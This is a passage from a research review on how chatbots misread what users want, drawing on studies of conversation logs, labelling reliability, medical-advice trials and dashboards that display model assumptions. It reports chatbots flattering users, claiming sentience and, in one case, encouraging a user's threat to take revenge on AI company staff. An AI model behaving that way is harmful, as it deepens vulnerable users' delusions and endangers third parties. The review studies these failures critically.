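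| Users' skill with AI | Conversations with a failure | Invisible share of failures | Conversations with only invisible failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 24% | 85.6% | About 21% |
| High | 64% | 22.1% | About 14% |

The last column is the product of the other two. The most skilled users had more failures overall, partly because they brought harder tasks, but fewer that passed without a reaction.

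The comparison is partly circular because the model rated users' skill from the same transcripts, and passive acceptance of replies was the strongest single sign of low skill. Users who object therefore tend to be rated as skilled, so the study doesn't show that learning to use AI makes people notice more failures. It still shows that a chatbot could have a lower invisible share only because its users complain more.

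The follow-up also revealed a problem with WildChat as a sample of ordinary use. About 16 percent of the conversations were variations on a single prompt that spread widely in 2023. The prompt was for the image generator Midjourney and often gave users something other than what they had specified. Potts and Sudhof excluded these conversations from the figures above. The larger study covers part of the same period and probably contains many copies of the prompt too. If so, this prompt accounts for many of the failures in that study.

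### Friction in conversations with Claude

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied 249,834 conversations held on Anthropic's Claude.ai website in April and May 2026. Anthropic labelled the conversations using Clio, a system that protects privacy by releasing only summaries of groups of conversations.

Shao and colleagues use *friction* for anything that slows the user's progress, including misunderstandings, wrong answers and unmet expectations. In one of their examples, from WildChat, a user asked for a comic video script in which "the NK" answers the web's most common questions, and ChatGPT wrote one about North Korea. The user revealed the misreading by replying "NK as in Night King", a villain from the television series *Game of Thrones*, and ChatGPT wrote a new script.

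Clio found friction in 49.7 percent of the Claude conversations, with these sources:

| Source of friction | Share of conversations with friction |
|---|---|
| A vague request that the model then misinterpreted | 42.0% |
| The model alone, mostly through limited ability or invented facts | 38.6% |
| The user alone, mostly through a vague request | 19.4% |

The first row corresponds to about 21 percent of all conversations.

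In 78.7 percent of the conversations with friction, users tried to resolve it. About half corrected the misunderstanding directly or supplied missing material, and 22.3 percent reworded their request. According to the model that labelled the conversations, the friction led to progress in 61.8 percent of cases where users made direct corrections and 67.1 percent where they asked a clarifying question or otherwise checked for a misunderstanding. The rate was higher for some narrower strategies: 81.5 percent when users challenged the assistant's reasoning, 80.3 percent when they asked for something simpler and 76.8 percent when they corrected a factual error.

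Rewording a request ended without progress more often than other responses did, including in 19.8 percent of cases where users changed only the language. A correction such as "NK as in Night King" rules out the wrong interpretation, while a reworded request may fit it just as well. But the success rates don't show that corrections would work equally well for everyone, because users chose their own strategies and can correct a misunderstanding only if they can tell what went wrong.

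### Why the two studies don't conflict

In one study, users showed no reaction to 79 percent of failures, while in the other they responded actively to friction in 78.7 percent of cases. Both results can be right because the studies selected different events.

In an invented example, a chatbot misreads 100 users and 20 of them object. A classifier that looks for friction will easily find those 20, along with perhaps five others who change the subject or give up, and so will report that 80 percent of misread users objected (20 of 25). A classifier that looks for failed replies, and recognizes all 100, will put the figure at 20 percent.

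The division is less clear in practice, because Shao and colleagues' classifier could also count a wrong answer that the user accepted. The studies also covered different chatbots, users and years, so the difference between them can't be attributed to definitions alone. Still, a user who accepts a plausible reply to the wrong question may show no sign of friction, so the count would miss most hidden misreadings.

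### One breakdown after another

Shaikh and colleagues studied how people and chatbots keep their shared understanding accurate. They used WildChat, logs from Microsoft's Bing Chat, and MultiWOZ, a set of conversations in which a person played the assistant. They used GPT-4o-mini to label whether each turn clarified something, corrected a misunderstanding or moved the conversation on.

Users of the two chatbots clarified something in 6 percent of their turns, compared with 2 percent for the chatbots. The researchers present this as evidence that language models clarify much less than people do. However, the people playing assistants in MultiWOZ also clarified in only 2 percent of their turns, and their users did so in 3 percent. The chatbots and human assistants differed more in how much they wrote. The chatbots gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45 percent of their turns,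 compared with 5 percent for the human assistants. The researchers say direct comparison is difficult because the tasks differed between the collections.

Breakdowns tended to follow one another. In WildChat, 12 percent of first turns were attempts to fix a misunderstanding, such as a correction or a reworded request. After one such attempt, the chance that the next turn would be another rose to 30 percent. In Bing Chat, the figures were 8 and 32 percent. This fits Laban and Hayashi's finding that a model's early assumptions persist, but difficult requests and demanding users would produce the same pattern even if one breakdown did not cause the next.

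Shaikh and colleagues also used WildChat to build a test of whether models take the initiative when they should. They trained a model to predict from a user's message alone whether the user would correct, clarify or build on the reply, and kept requests it predicted correctly. One was "I need to remove a heart", which could concern a drawing, a dating app or a transplant. When a request called for a clarifying or follow-up question, the models they tested asked one only about 2 percent of the time. These included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced.

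### Transcripts of delusional spirals

WildChat rarely shows what happened to a user after the conversation. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses the logs of 19 people, provided by users or family members who reported psychological harm from a chatbot. The logs contain 391,562 messages, and where the researchers could identify the chatbot, it was usually GPT-4o. Journalists had independently confirmed some of the events.

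A model labelled each message using 28 categories. The chatbots described the user or the user's ideas as highly important in 37.5 percent of their messages, and claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2 percent. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5 percent of their messages. The researchers selected people who had been harmed and left out logs without signs of delusion, so these figures do not measure how common such conversations are.

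One user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wrote that he would find a way to kill people there. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back and then take revenge if he still wanted to. It may have mistaken a sincere threat for fiction, where such a reply might have suited a character, or it may have recognized the threat as sincere and encouraged him anyway. We can't tell which from the transcript, or from the estimates of users' wishes that Cheng and colleagues obtained by showing similar transcripts to other models.

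The labelling model had the same problem. Moore and colleagues revised its instructions many times to help it distinguish role-play from sincere statements, but it still made mistakes.

In these logs, the absence of a complaint is poor evidence of a good reply. Many of the users welcomed the chatbot's praise and affection, and conversations tended to continue longer after such messages. A researcher looking only for objections would have found little wrong in those exchanges, although the harm was serious enough that the users or their families later reported it.

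### How reliable the labels are

Researchers often measure agreement between two labellers with *Cohen's kappa*:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters when a label is rare. Potts and Sudhof's models agreed on the "silent assumption" signal 81 percent of the time, but κ was only 0.20, which implies that they would have agreed about 76 percent of the time by chance. This signal is one of the most relevant to misreading, but it was among the least reliable.

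Agreement on the final labels was higher. When Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both worked from the report of signals, κ was 0.73 for the silent mismatch and 0.32 for the drift. When they read the conversations instead, κ for the silent mismatch fell to 0.50. A shared report makes agreement easier, but if the report is wrong, both models can make the same mistake. Potts and Sudhof read some transcripts to develop the categories, but their published agreement figures compare the models only with each other.

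The other studies compared their labels with human judgments, to different degrees:

| Study | Comparison with human labels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues | 560 judgments of messages | 77.9% accuracy; κ = 0.57 |
| Shaikh and colleagues | 30 conversations | Average F1 of 0.75 |
| Shao and colleagues | 10 conversations for each label | 100% accuracy after revision |

The perfect score is the weakest of these results, because Shao and colleagues started at 56 percent accuracy and revised the instructions until the model labelled the same ten conversations correctly. Even on ten new conversations, a classifier that is right 74 percent of the time would get a perfect score about once in 20 attempts. The researchers couldn't check the labels against the Claude conversations, because they couldn't read any of them through Clio.

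A closer check by Moore and colleagues shows how unreliable a model's rare labels can be. Two of the researchers read all 133 messages that the model had marked as expressing violent thoughts, and accepted the label for only 82. They accepted it for 69 of the 81 messages marked as expressing suicidal thoughts.

Silent mismatches are probably harder to label, because the labeller has to decide that the user wanted something neither party mentions. A capable model can detect that an older one missed the user's intent if the conversation contains enough evidence of it. Without that evidence, the labeller has to guess, as the chatbot did. A labelling model may also make the same assumptions as the chatbot about what people usually want, and so approve a reply that was based on a misreading.

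### What rate can be derived

The closest available figure for hidden misreadings is the number of silent mismatches in WildChat. There were more of them than the 7,632 visible failures, so the labels put them in at least 7.6 percent of the 100,000 conversations. The true rate could be quite different, because

labelled rate = true rate × share of real cases found + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate.

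A labeller can flag the same share of conversations at very different true rates, depending on its error rates. Suppose, using invented error rates, that a labeller flags 80 percent of the real cases and 6 percent of the other conversations. If the true rate were 3 percent, it would flag about 8 percent of all conversations. A labeller that flags 60 percent of the real cases and 1 percent of the others would also flag about 8 percent if the true rate were 12 percent. Nobody has measured these error rates for the silent mismatch by checking labels against what users actually wanted.

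The other categories can't fill the gap because they mix misreadings with other problems. A walkaway, for example, may mean that the user was misread, lost interest or got enough to continue alone. The 79 percent therefore isn't the share of misreadings that stay hidden.

In Shao and colleagues' results, a misinterpretation compounded a vague request in 21 percent of conversations, but many of those users noticed and said so. If the share who took no active steps was the same as for friction in general, about 4 percent of all conversations would contain such a misinterpretation and no attempt to fix it. That estimate includes some users who noticed the problem and gave up, and it leaves out those whose misreading caused no friction.

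The logs therefore provide neither a minimum nor a maximum for the rate of hidden misreading. To estimate it, researchers would have to ask users what they had wanted and compare those answers with the replies the users accepted.

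## Experiments with people: clarifying questions and displayed assumptions

In an experiment with people, researchers can give every participant the same problem. The researchers then know what information the chatbot needs and whether each participant ends up with the right answer.

Bean, Payne and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,298 people in the UK for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026; preprint 2025). Participants read descriptions drawn from a set of ten common medical situations and had to say what the condition might be and what kind of care to seek. Some used a language model, and others used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

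CancerConnect's *Are AI Chatbots Safe for Medical Advice?* reports that when researchers gave the situations directly to the models, they named a likely condition in about 95 percent of cases and recommended suitable care in more than half. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 35 percent of cases and chose suitable care in fewer than 45 percent. They did no better than the comparison group. Bean and colleagues advise people to rely on online searches or their own judgment instead.

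The models could identify most of the conditions, so much of the loss must have occurred in the conversation or in what people took from it. In the 30 conversations the researchers read, participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes replied with misleading or incorrect information.

Suppose someone has a sudden, severe headache and a stiff neck, and types "bad headache, what should I take?" A model that assumes an ordinary headache will suggest a painkiller. The user doesn't know that the stiff neck matters, so they have no reason to mention it or to doubt the reply. The model has the medical knowledge to ask about it, so a clarifying question is more useful here than advising the user to check the answer.

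The trial doesn't show how much of the loss came from misreadings. A participant could also have overlooked a correct answer, and 30 conversations are too few for a reliable breakdown. The participants worked from written descriptions, whereas someone who is ill can notice a new symptom during the conversation. The trial also didn't compare a chatbot that asked questions with one that didn't.

### Showing users what the model assumes about them

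In Bean and colleagues' trial, participants could only infer the model's assumptions from its replies. Chen and colleagues built a dashboard that displays some of a model's assumptions beside the chat window. It shows the model's most probable estimate of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, with its confidence as a percentage. Every trait starts as "unknown". The user can set a trait to 100 or 0 percent, which steers the model's activations and produces a new reply.

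The researchers tried it with 19 people, 11 women and 8 men. Most were students or researchers with backgrounds in science or technology, and all had used chatbots before. Each participant asked for advice on an outfit for a friend's birthday party, a travel itinerary and an exercise plan. They did one task with an ordinary chat window, one with the display alone and one with the display and its controls. They said aloud what they were thinking as they worked.

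After six turns, the displayed estimates of age, gender and education were right 78 percent of the time on average. The researchers didn't ask participants about their socioeconomic status, so they couldn't check that estimate. Across all turns, the estimates were right more often for men (70.4 percent) than for women (58.6 percent), though the gap is uncertain with so few participants.

One man kept getting suggestions for dresses although he had said nothing about his gender. The dashboard showed that the model's estimate of his gender was female. He could have noticed the dresses without the dashboard, but it gave him a likely reason for them and a way to correct the estimate. Chen and colleagues saw several such matches between a wrong estimate and the model's replies.

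The controls also let participants compare their reply with the one another kind of user would have received, which revealed effects that a single reply would have hidden. When the same man asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives and set his socioeconomic status toward "low", the model shortened the trip to eight days. One woman thought she got better answers after setting her gender to male, and three other participants found that the replies became more detailed when they did the same. Nearly half of the participants found behavior they considered biased.

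These discoveries may exaggerate what happens in ordinary use, because the designers chose how strongly the controls steer the model. The study also didn't count how many wrong assumptions participants caught with and without the display. It shows that people can notice a wrong estimate when it is on the screen and concerns a fact they know about themselves.

A user's purpose is harder to display than their age or gender. A user who sees "wants reassurance: 80 percent" may not be sure whether that is wrong, and may change their mind after reading it. The dashboard had no category for intent, so the study did not test whether people could correct an estimate of their intent as easily as the man corrected the estimate of his gender.

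### Showing users how the model is behaving

A display can also describe the chatbot itself. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, showed people readings of six traits in Llama 3.1 8B: empathy, toxicity, sycophancy, romantic tone, sophistication and how robotic it was. For each trait, the researchers found a direction **v** by subtracting the model's average activations when it showed the opposite trait from those when it showed the trait. The reading is

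score = (**a** · **v**) / ‖**v**‖²,

where **a** is the activations at the end of the user's message, just before the reply begins.

The study had 246 participants. Each read the instructions that set the chatbot's personality, predicted its traits, chatted with it for ten minutes and then rated the traits again. In the first round, participants saw no readings. In the second, the researchers randomly gave each person a list of trait definitions, a chart based only on the chatbot's instructions, or a chart that changed after every message, with a history of earlier readings.

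To measure how far a person's ratings were from the readings, the researchers used

error = √(⅙ Σ (rating − score)²),

with ratings on a scale from −1 to 1 and the sum running over the six traits. Someone who missed every trait by 0.5 would have an error of 0.5. In the first round, talking to the chatbot didn't help. For an ordinary assistant, the average error was 0.57 before the chat and 0.63 after it. For a chatbot told to play roles and express opinions, it rose from 0.63 to 0.71.

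In the second round, people with either chart judged the chatbot's average behavior more accurately than people with only the definitions, by 0.36 standard deviations. People with the changing chart were more accurate than those with the fixed one, by 0.32 standard deviations. These effects are modest, and the benefit appeared mostly with the role-playing chatbot.

"More accurately" here means closer to the numbers behind the chart. A participant who averaged the numbers in the history panel would score well without understanding the chatbot any better. Karny and colleagues argue that participants couldn't simply copy the answer because they had to combine readings from the whole conversation. Copying the last reading wouldn't have been enough, but the changing chart still gave participants most of the information they needed.

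One participant ignored the chart and judged the chatbot by its words, calling it "very kind and empathetic" and giving it the highest possible empathy rating. The model's empathy score was negative on every turn and averaged −0.38, so the rating counts as a large error in the study. But the replies did read as supportive, so it isn't clear that the participant was wrong unless the score predicts something about the replies that a careful reader would miss.

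When instructions told the model to show a trait at a level from 1 to 10, the intended level accounted for at least 90 percent of the variation in the score for every trait. But sycophancy, the trait most relevant to misreading users' wishes, was hard to change within a conversation. Messages designed to make the ordinary assistant more sycophantic raised its sycophancy score by 0.06 on average, while messages designed to make it more empathetic raised its empathy score by 0.66.

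A chart like this doesn't show users what the model thinks they want, but it might still help indirectly. Someone who has asked for criticism and sees the sycophancy reading rise could suspect that the chatbot is trying to please them, and say so. The study didn't test whether people would do this.

### Stating what the user implied

Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *Implicature in Interaction*, gave the interpretation to the model rather than to the user and asked people whether the replies improved. They wrote 30 messages that imply a wish for information ("I keep hearing about X and I do not get it"), imply a wish for guidance ("My laptop is slow and keeps crashing"), or mainly express a feeling ("I feel so relieved today").

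In the first experiment, 51 people sorted the messages into the three kinds using short definitions. They agreed only moderately. For a typical message, 72 percent chose the most common answer, but for the most ambiguous one only 43 percent did. The researchers then compared five models with the most common human answer:

| Model | Messages matching the most common human answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 of 30 |
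| GPT-4 | 22 of 30 |
| Mistral 7B | 16 of 30 |
| Llama 2 7B | 15 of 30 |
| GPT-3.5 | 10 of 30 |

Random guessing among three options would match about 10 of the 30, so GPT-3.5 did no better than chance. All five models are now old.

The second experiment used a slightly different set of five models. Each model wrote two replies to every message, one after being told what kind of message it was and what such a message aims to achieve, and one without this hint. Each of 84 participants rated 20 replies for relevance and overall quality on five-point scales. They did not know which version they were reading and did not see the two versions side by side.

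Replies written with the hint got higher ratings on both scales. The differences were small:

| Implied wish | Gain in relevance | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Guidance | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Acknowledgment of a feeling | 0.36 | 0.33 |

The gains for information were within the margin of error. This may be because a model that misses the point of a message usually supplies information anyway. However, the differences between the three kinds were too small to be reliable.

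In the third experiment, 29 new participants saw pairs of replies side by side and preferred the one written with the hint in 196 of 290 choices (67.6 percent). Hota and Jokinen had picked the ten pairs from cases where ratings in the second experiment differed by more than two points, so the figure doesn't measure how often people would prefer such replies in general.

The hint came from the researchers, who had written the messages and knew what they were supposed to imply. The experiments therefore show how much readers value a correct interpretation, but not whether a model can produce one. A chatbot that wrote its own hints would sometimes get them wrong, which might make its replies worse. The participants also judged replies to messages somebody else had written. They could say whether a reply seemed to fit the message, but they had no purpose of their own to check it against.

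Kwon likewise found that stating the sender's intent helped a small model, while telling it to consider the intent made its replies worse. Giving a model a confirmed interpretation seems to help more than encouraging it to guess, and the obvious way to confirm an interpretation is to ask the user.

### Prompting and training models to ask

A model may be more likely to ask clarifying questions if its prompt lists the information it lacks about the user. The Severance Schema, a method from July 2026, adds such a list to the model's instructions, covering six areas: physicality, temporality, consequences, continuity, multiplicity and interiority. In the running example, a reminder that the model has no information about the user's body might lead it to ask about injuries before writing a plan.

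In tests on five families of models, the schema reduced sycophancy, harmful advice and invented facts. When information about the user was missing, models using it asked clarifying questions instead of making confident guesses. The schema is promising because it needs no retraining. But the tests measured only the models' replies, not whether users would answer the questions or whether their answers would prevent a misreading.

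*CollabLLM* (2025) describes a way to train models to ask clarifying questions by scoring each reply on how the conversation goes afterwards. A second language model plays the user for several more turns, and the training rewards replies that lead to a good result with little wasted effort. This puts clarifying questions at less of a disadvantage than when raters score replies one at a time.

In tests with simulated users, this training improved task performance by 18.5 percent on average compared with the baseline models. Another language model rated the quality of interaction 46.3 percent higher. In a test with 201 people, user satisfaction was 17.6 percent higher and participants spent 10.4 percent less time.

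The test with people is more important because a person, unlike a typical simulated user, may skip the question, misunderstand it or leave. Bean and colleagues found that simulated interactions didn't predict the problems that arose when people used the models. Simulated users can also give false answers, as in Sikes and Sreedharan's planning puzzles.

Even in its experiment with real people, *CollabLLM* compares whole ways of conversing. The trained model may have saved time by asking good questions, writing shorter drafts or making more useful suggestions. To find out what the questions contribute, researchers could give people two versions of the same model, one of which can't ask questions, and compare the results with what each person had said beforehand that they wanted.

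### What asking and displaying cost the user

The most obvious drawback of a clarifying question is the extra turn. *CollabLLM* provides the best evidence that asking can still save time overall, since people finished sooner with a model trained to collaborate. By the ask-or-guess rule, the saving should be largest for tasks such as writing long documents, where a wrong guess means a rewrite.

Asking users for everything in advance takes a lot of their time. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), participants took a median of 26 minutes to fill in a survey about their background, personality and life before a five-day trial of chatbots that gave relationship advice. The researchers paid them, but few people would spend that long on one before asking an ordinary question. The survey also couldn't reveal what a person would want from a particular message later in the week.

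There is less evidence about annoyance. The higher satisfaction in the *CollabLLM* test suggests that well-chosen questions don't irritate people much on average, but it provides little evidence about badly chosen ones. Five participants in the dashboard study said, without being asked, that they preferred the controls to writing detailed prompts. One felt strongly about not having to keep typing the same personal information. A display that the user can correct may therefore be less tiring than a chatbot that asks for the same facts in every conversation.

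Displays also require users' attention. In Karny and colleagues' second round, people consulted the changing chart more often than the fixed one but found it less clear. They rated the two about equally practical.

Showing people a sensitive guess about themselves can also upset them. Five of the 19 dashboard participants said it was uncomfortable to see the model's estimates of them, and seven worried about privacy, including that companies might use the estimates for targeted advertising. Six said the display could be uncomfortable at times, particularly when it was wrong. One pointed out that a person with little money might not enjoy having to set their own status to "low". Another imagined a man whose friends mock him as feminine, and who then finds that a chatbot classifies him as a woman.

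Hiding the estimate would spare people this discomfort, but the estimate and its effects would remain. One participant said that if the model was always forming a picture of her, she would rather see it and be able to change it. Participants generally agreed, rating their wish to see the estimates at 6.1 out of 7 and their wish to use the controls at 6.0. But these were mostly highly educated people who had volunteered to try a new tool, and people with more to fear from a label might feel differently. Showing estimates only on request would avoid some of the discomfort, though users who didn't suspect a misreading would have little reason to look.

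The reactions may also change with time. In the five-day trial of 992 participants, Akbulut and colleagues found that repeated use affected people's views of the chatbot's competence and usefulness, and how close they felt to it, more than the chatbot's access to their personal information did. That access did affect how people shared information and sought advice. A single session with a dashboard can't show such changes, or whether people would still look at the display after a week.

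False reassurance is harder to detect than discomfort because users have no reason to report it. Ten dashboard participants linked their trust in the chatbot to whether its picture of them was correct. This is sensible if the display shows the estimate that shapes the reply, but probes like the dashboard's, which are trained to predict users' actual traits, can show the right trait while the model bases its reply on a wrong one.

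Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misreads 20 of 100 users. The display reveals the error to 15 of them but shows the other five their correct trait. It also shows the correct trait to the 80 users whom the model reads properly. In total, 85 people see their correct trait, and about 6 percent of them are misread. They have good reason to worry less than before, when the risk was 20 percent. But if they stop checking the replies altogether, the five misread users among them will be worse off than without the display.

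An earlier experiment suggests that a display can raise trust without changing much else. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, asked 80 people to design a chatbot for emotional support and showed about half of them a chart of the chatbot's predicted traits. The people who saw the chart rated it very helpful and trusted their chatbot more at the end (5.60 out of 7, compared with 5.13 for the others). Yet they revised their designs no more often than the others, ended up with similar chatbots and felt no better able to predict unintended behavior.

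The chart was also less reliable for some traits. In the researchers' own checks, the intended level of a trait explained 73 to 90 percent of the variation in the score for traits such as empathy and formality, but only about 56 percent for sycophancy and 34 percent for the tendency to invent facts. A reassuring score for invented facts therefore deserved less trust than a score for formality.

The evidence that the chart caused the extra trust is weak. The group that saw it had rated their trust slightly higher before seeing it, and the change in trust didn't clearly differ between the two groups. In the later and larger study by Karny and colleagues, however, people without a chart became more confident in their ability to predict the chatbot, by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale, while people with a chart showed no clear increase. This doesn't prove that the groups differed, but it also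 doesn't suggest that charts make people overconfident.

An outdated display can also mislead. One participant in the later study used the fixed chart to guide their ratings. The model's readings were strongly toward honesty for 10 of the 13 turns, but the participant rated it as mildly sycophantic, almost exactly as they had before the chat. Another participant with the same kind of chart noticed that the chatbot had become colder than the chart suggested, and trusted the replies instead. The researchers chose the first participant for an unusually large error and the second for an unusually small one, so the cases can't show how common either response is.
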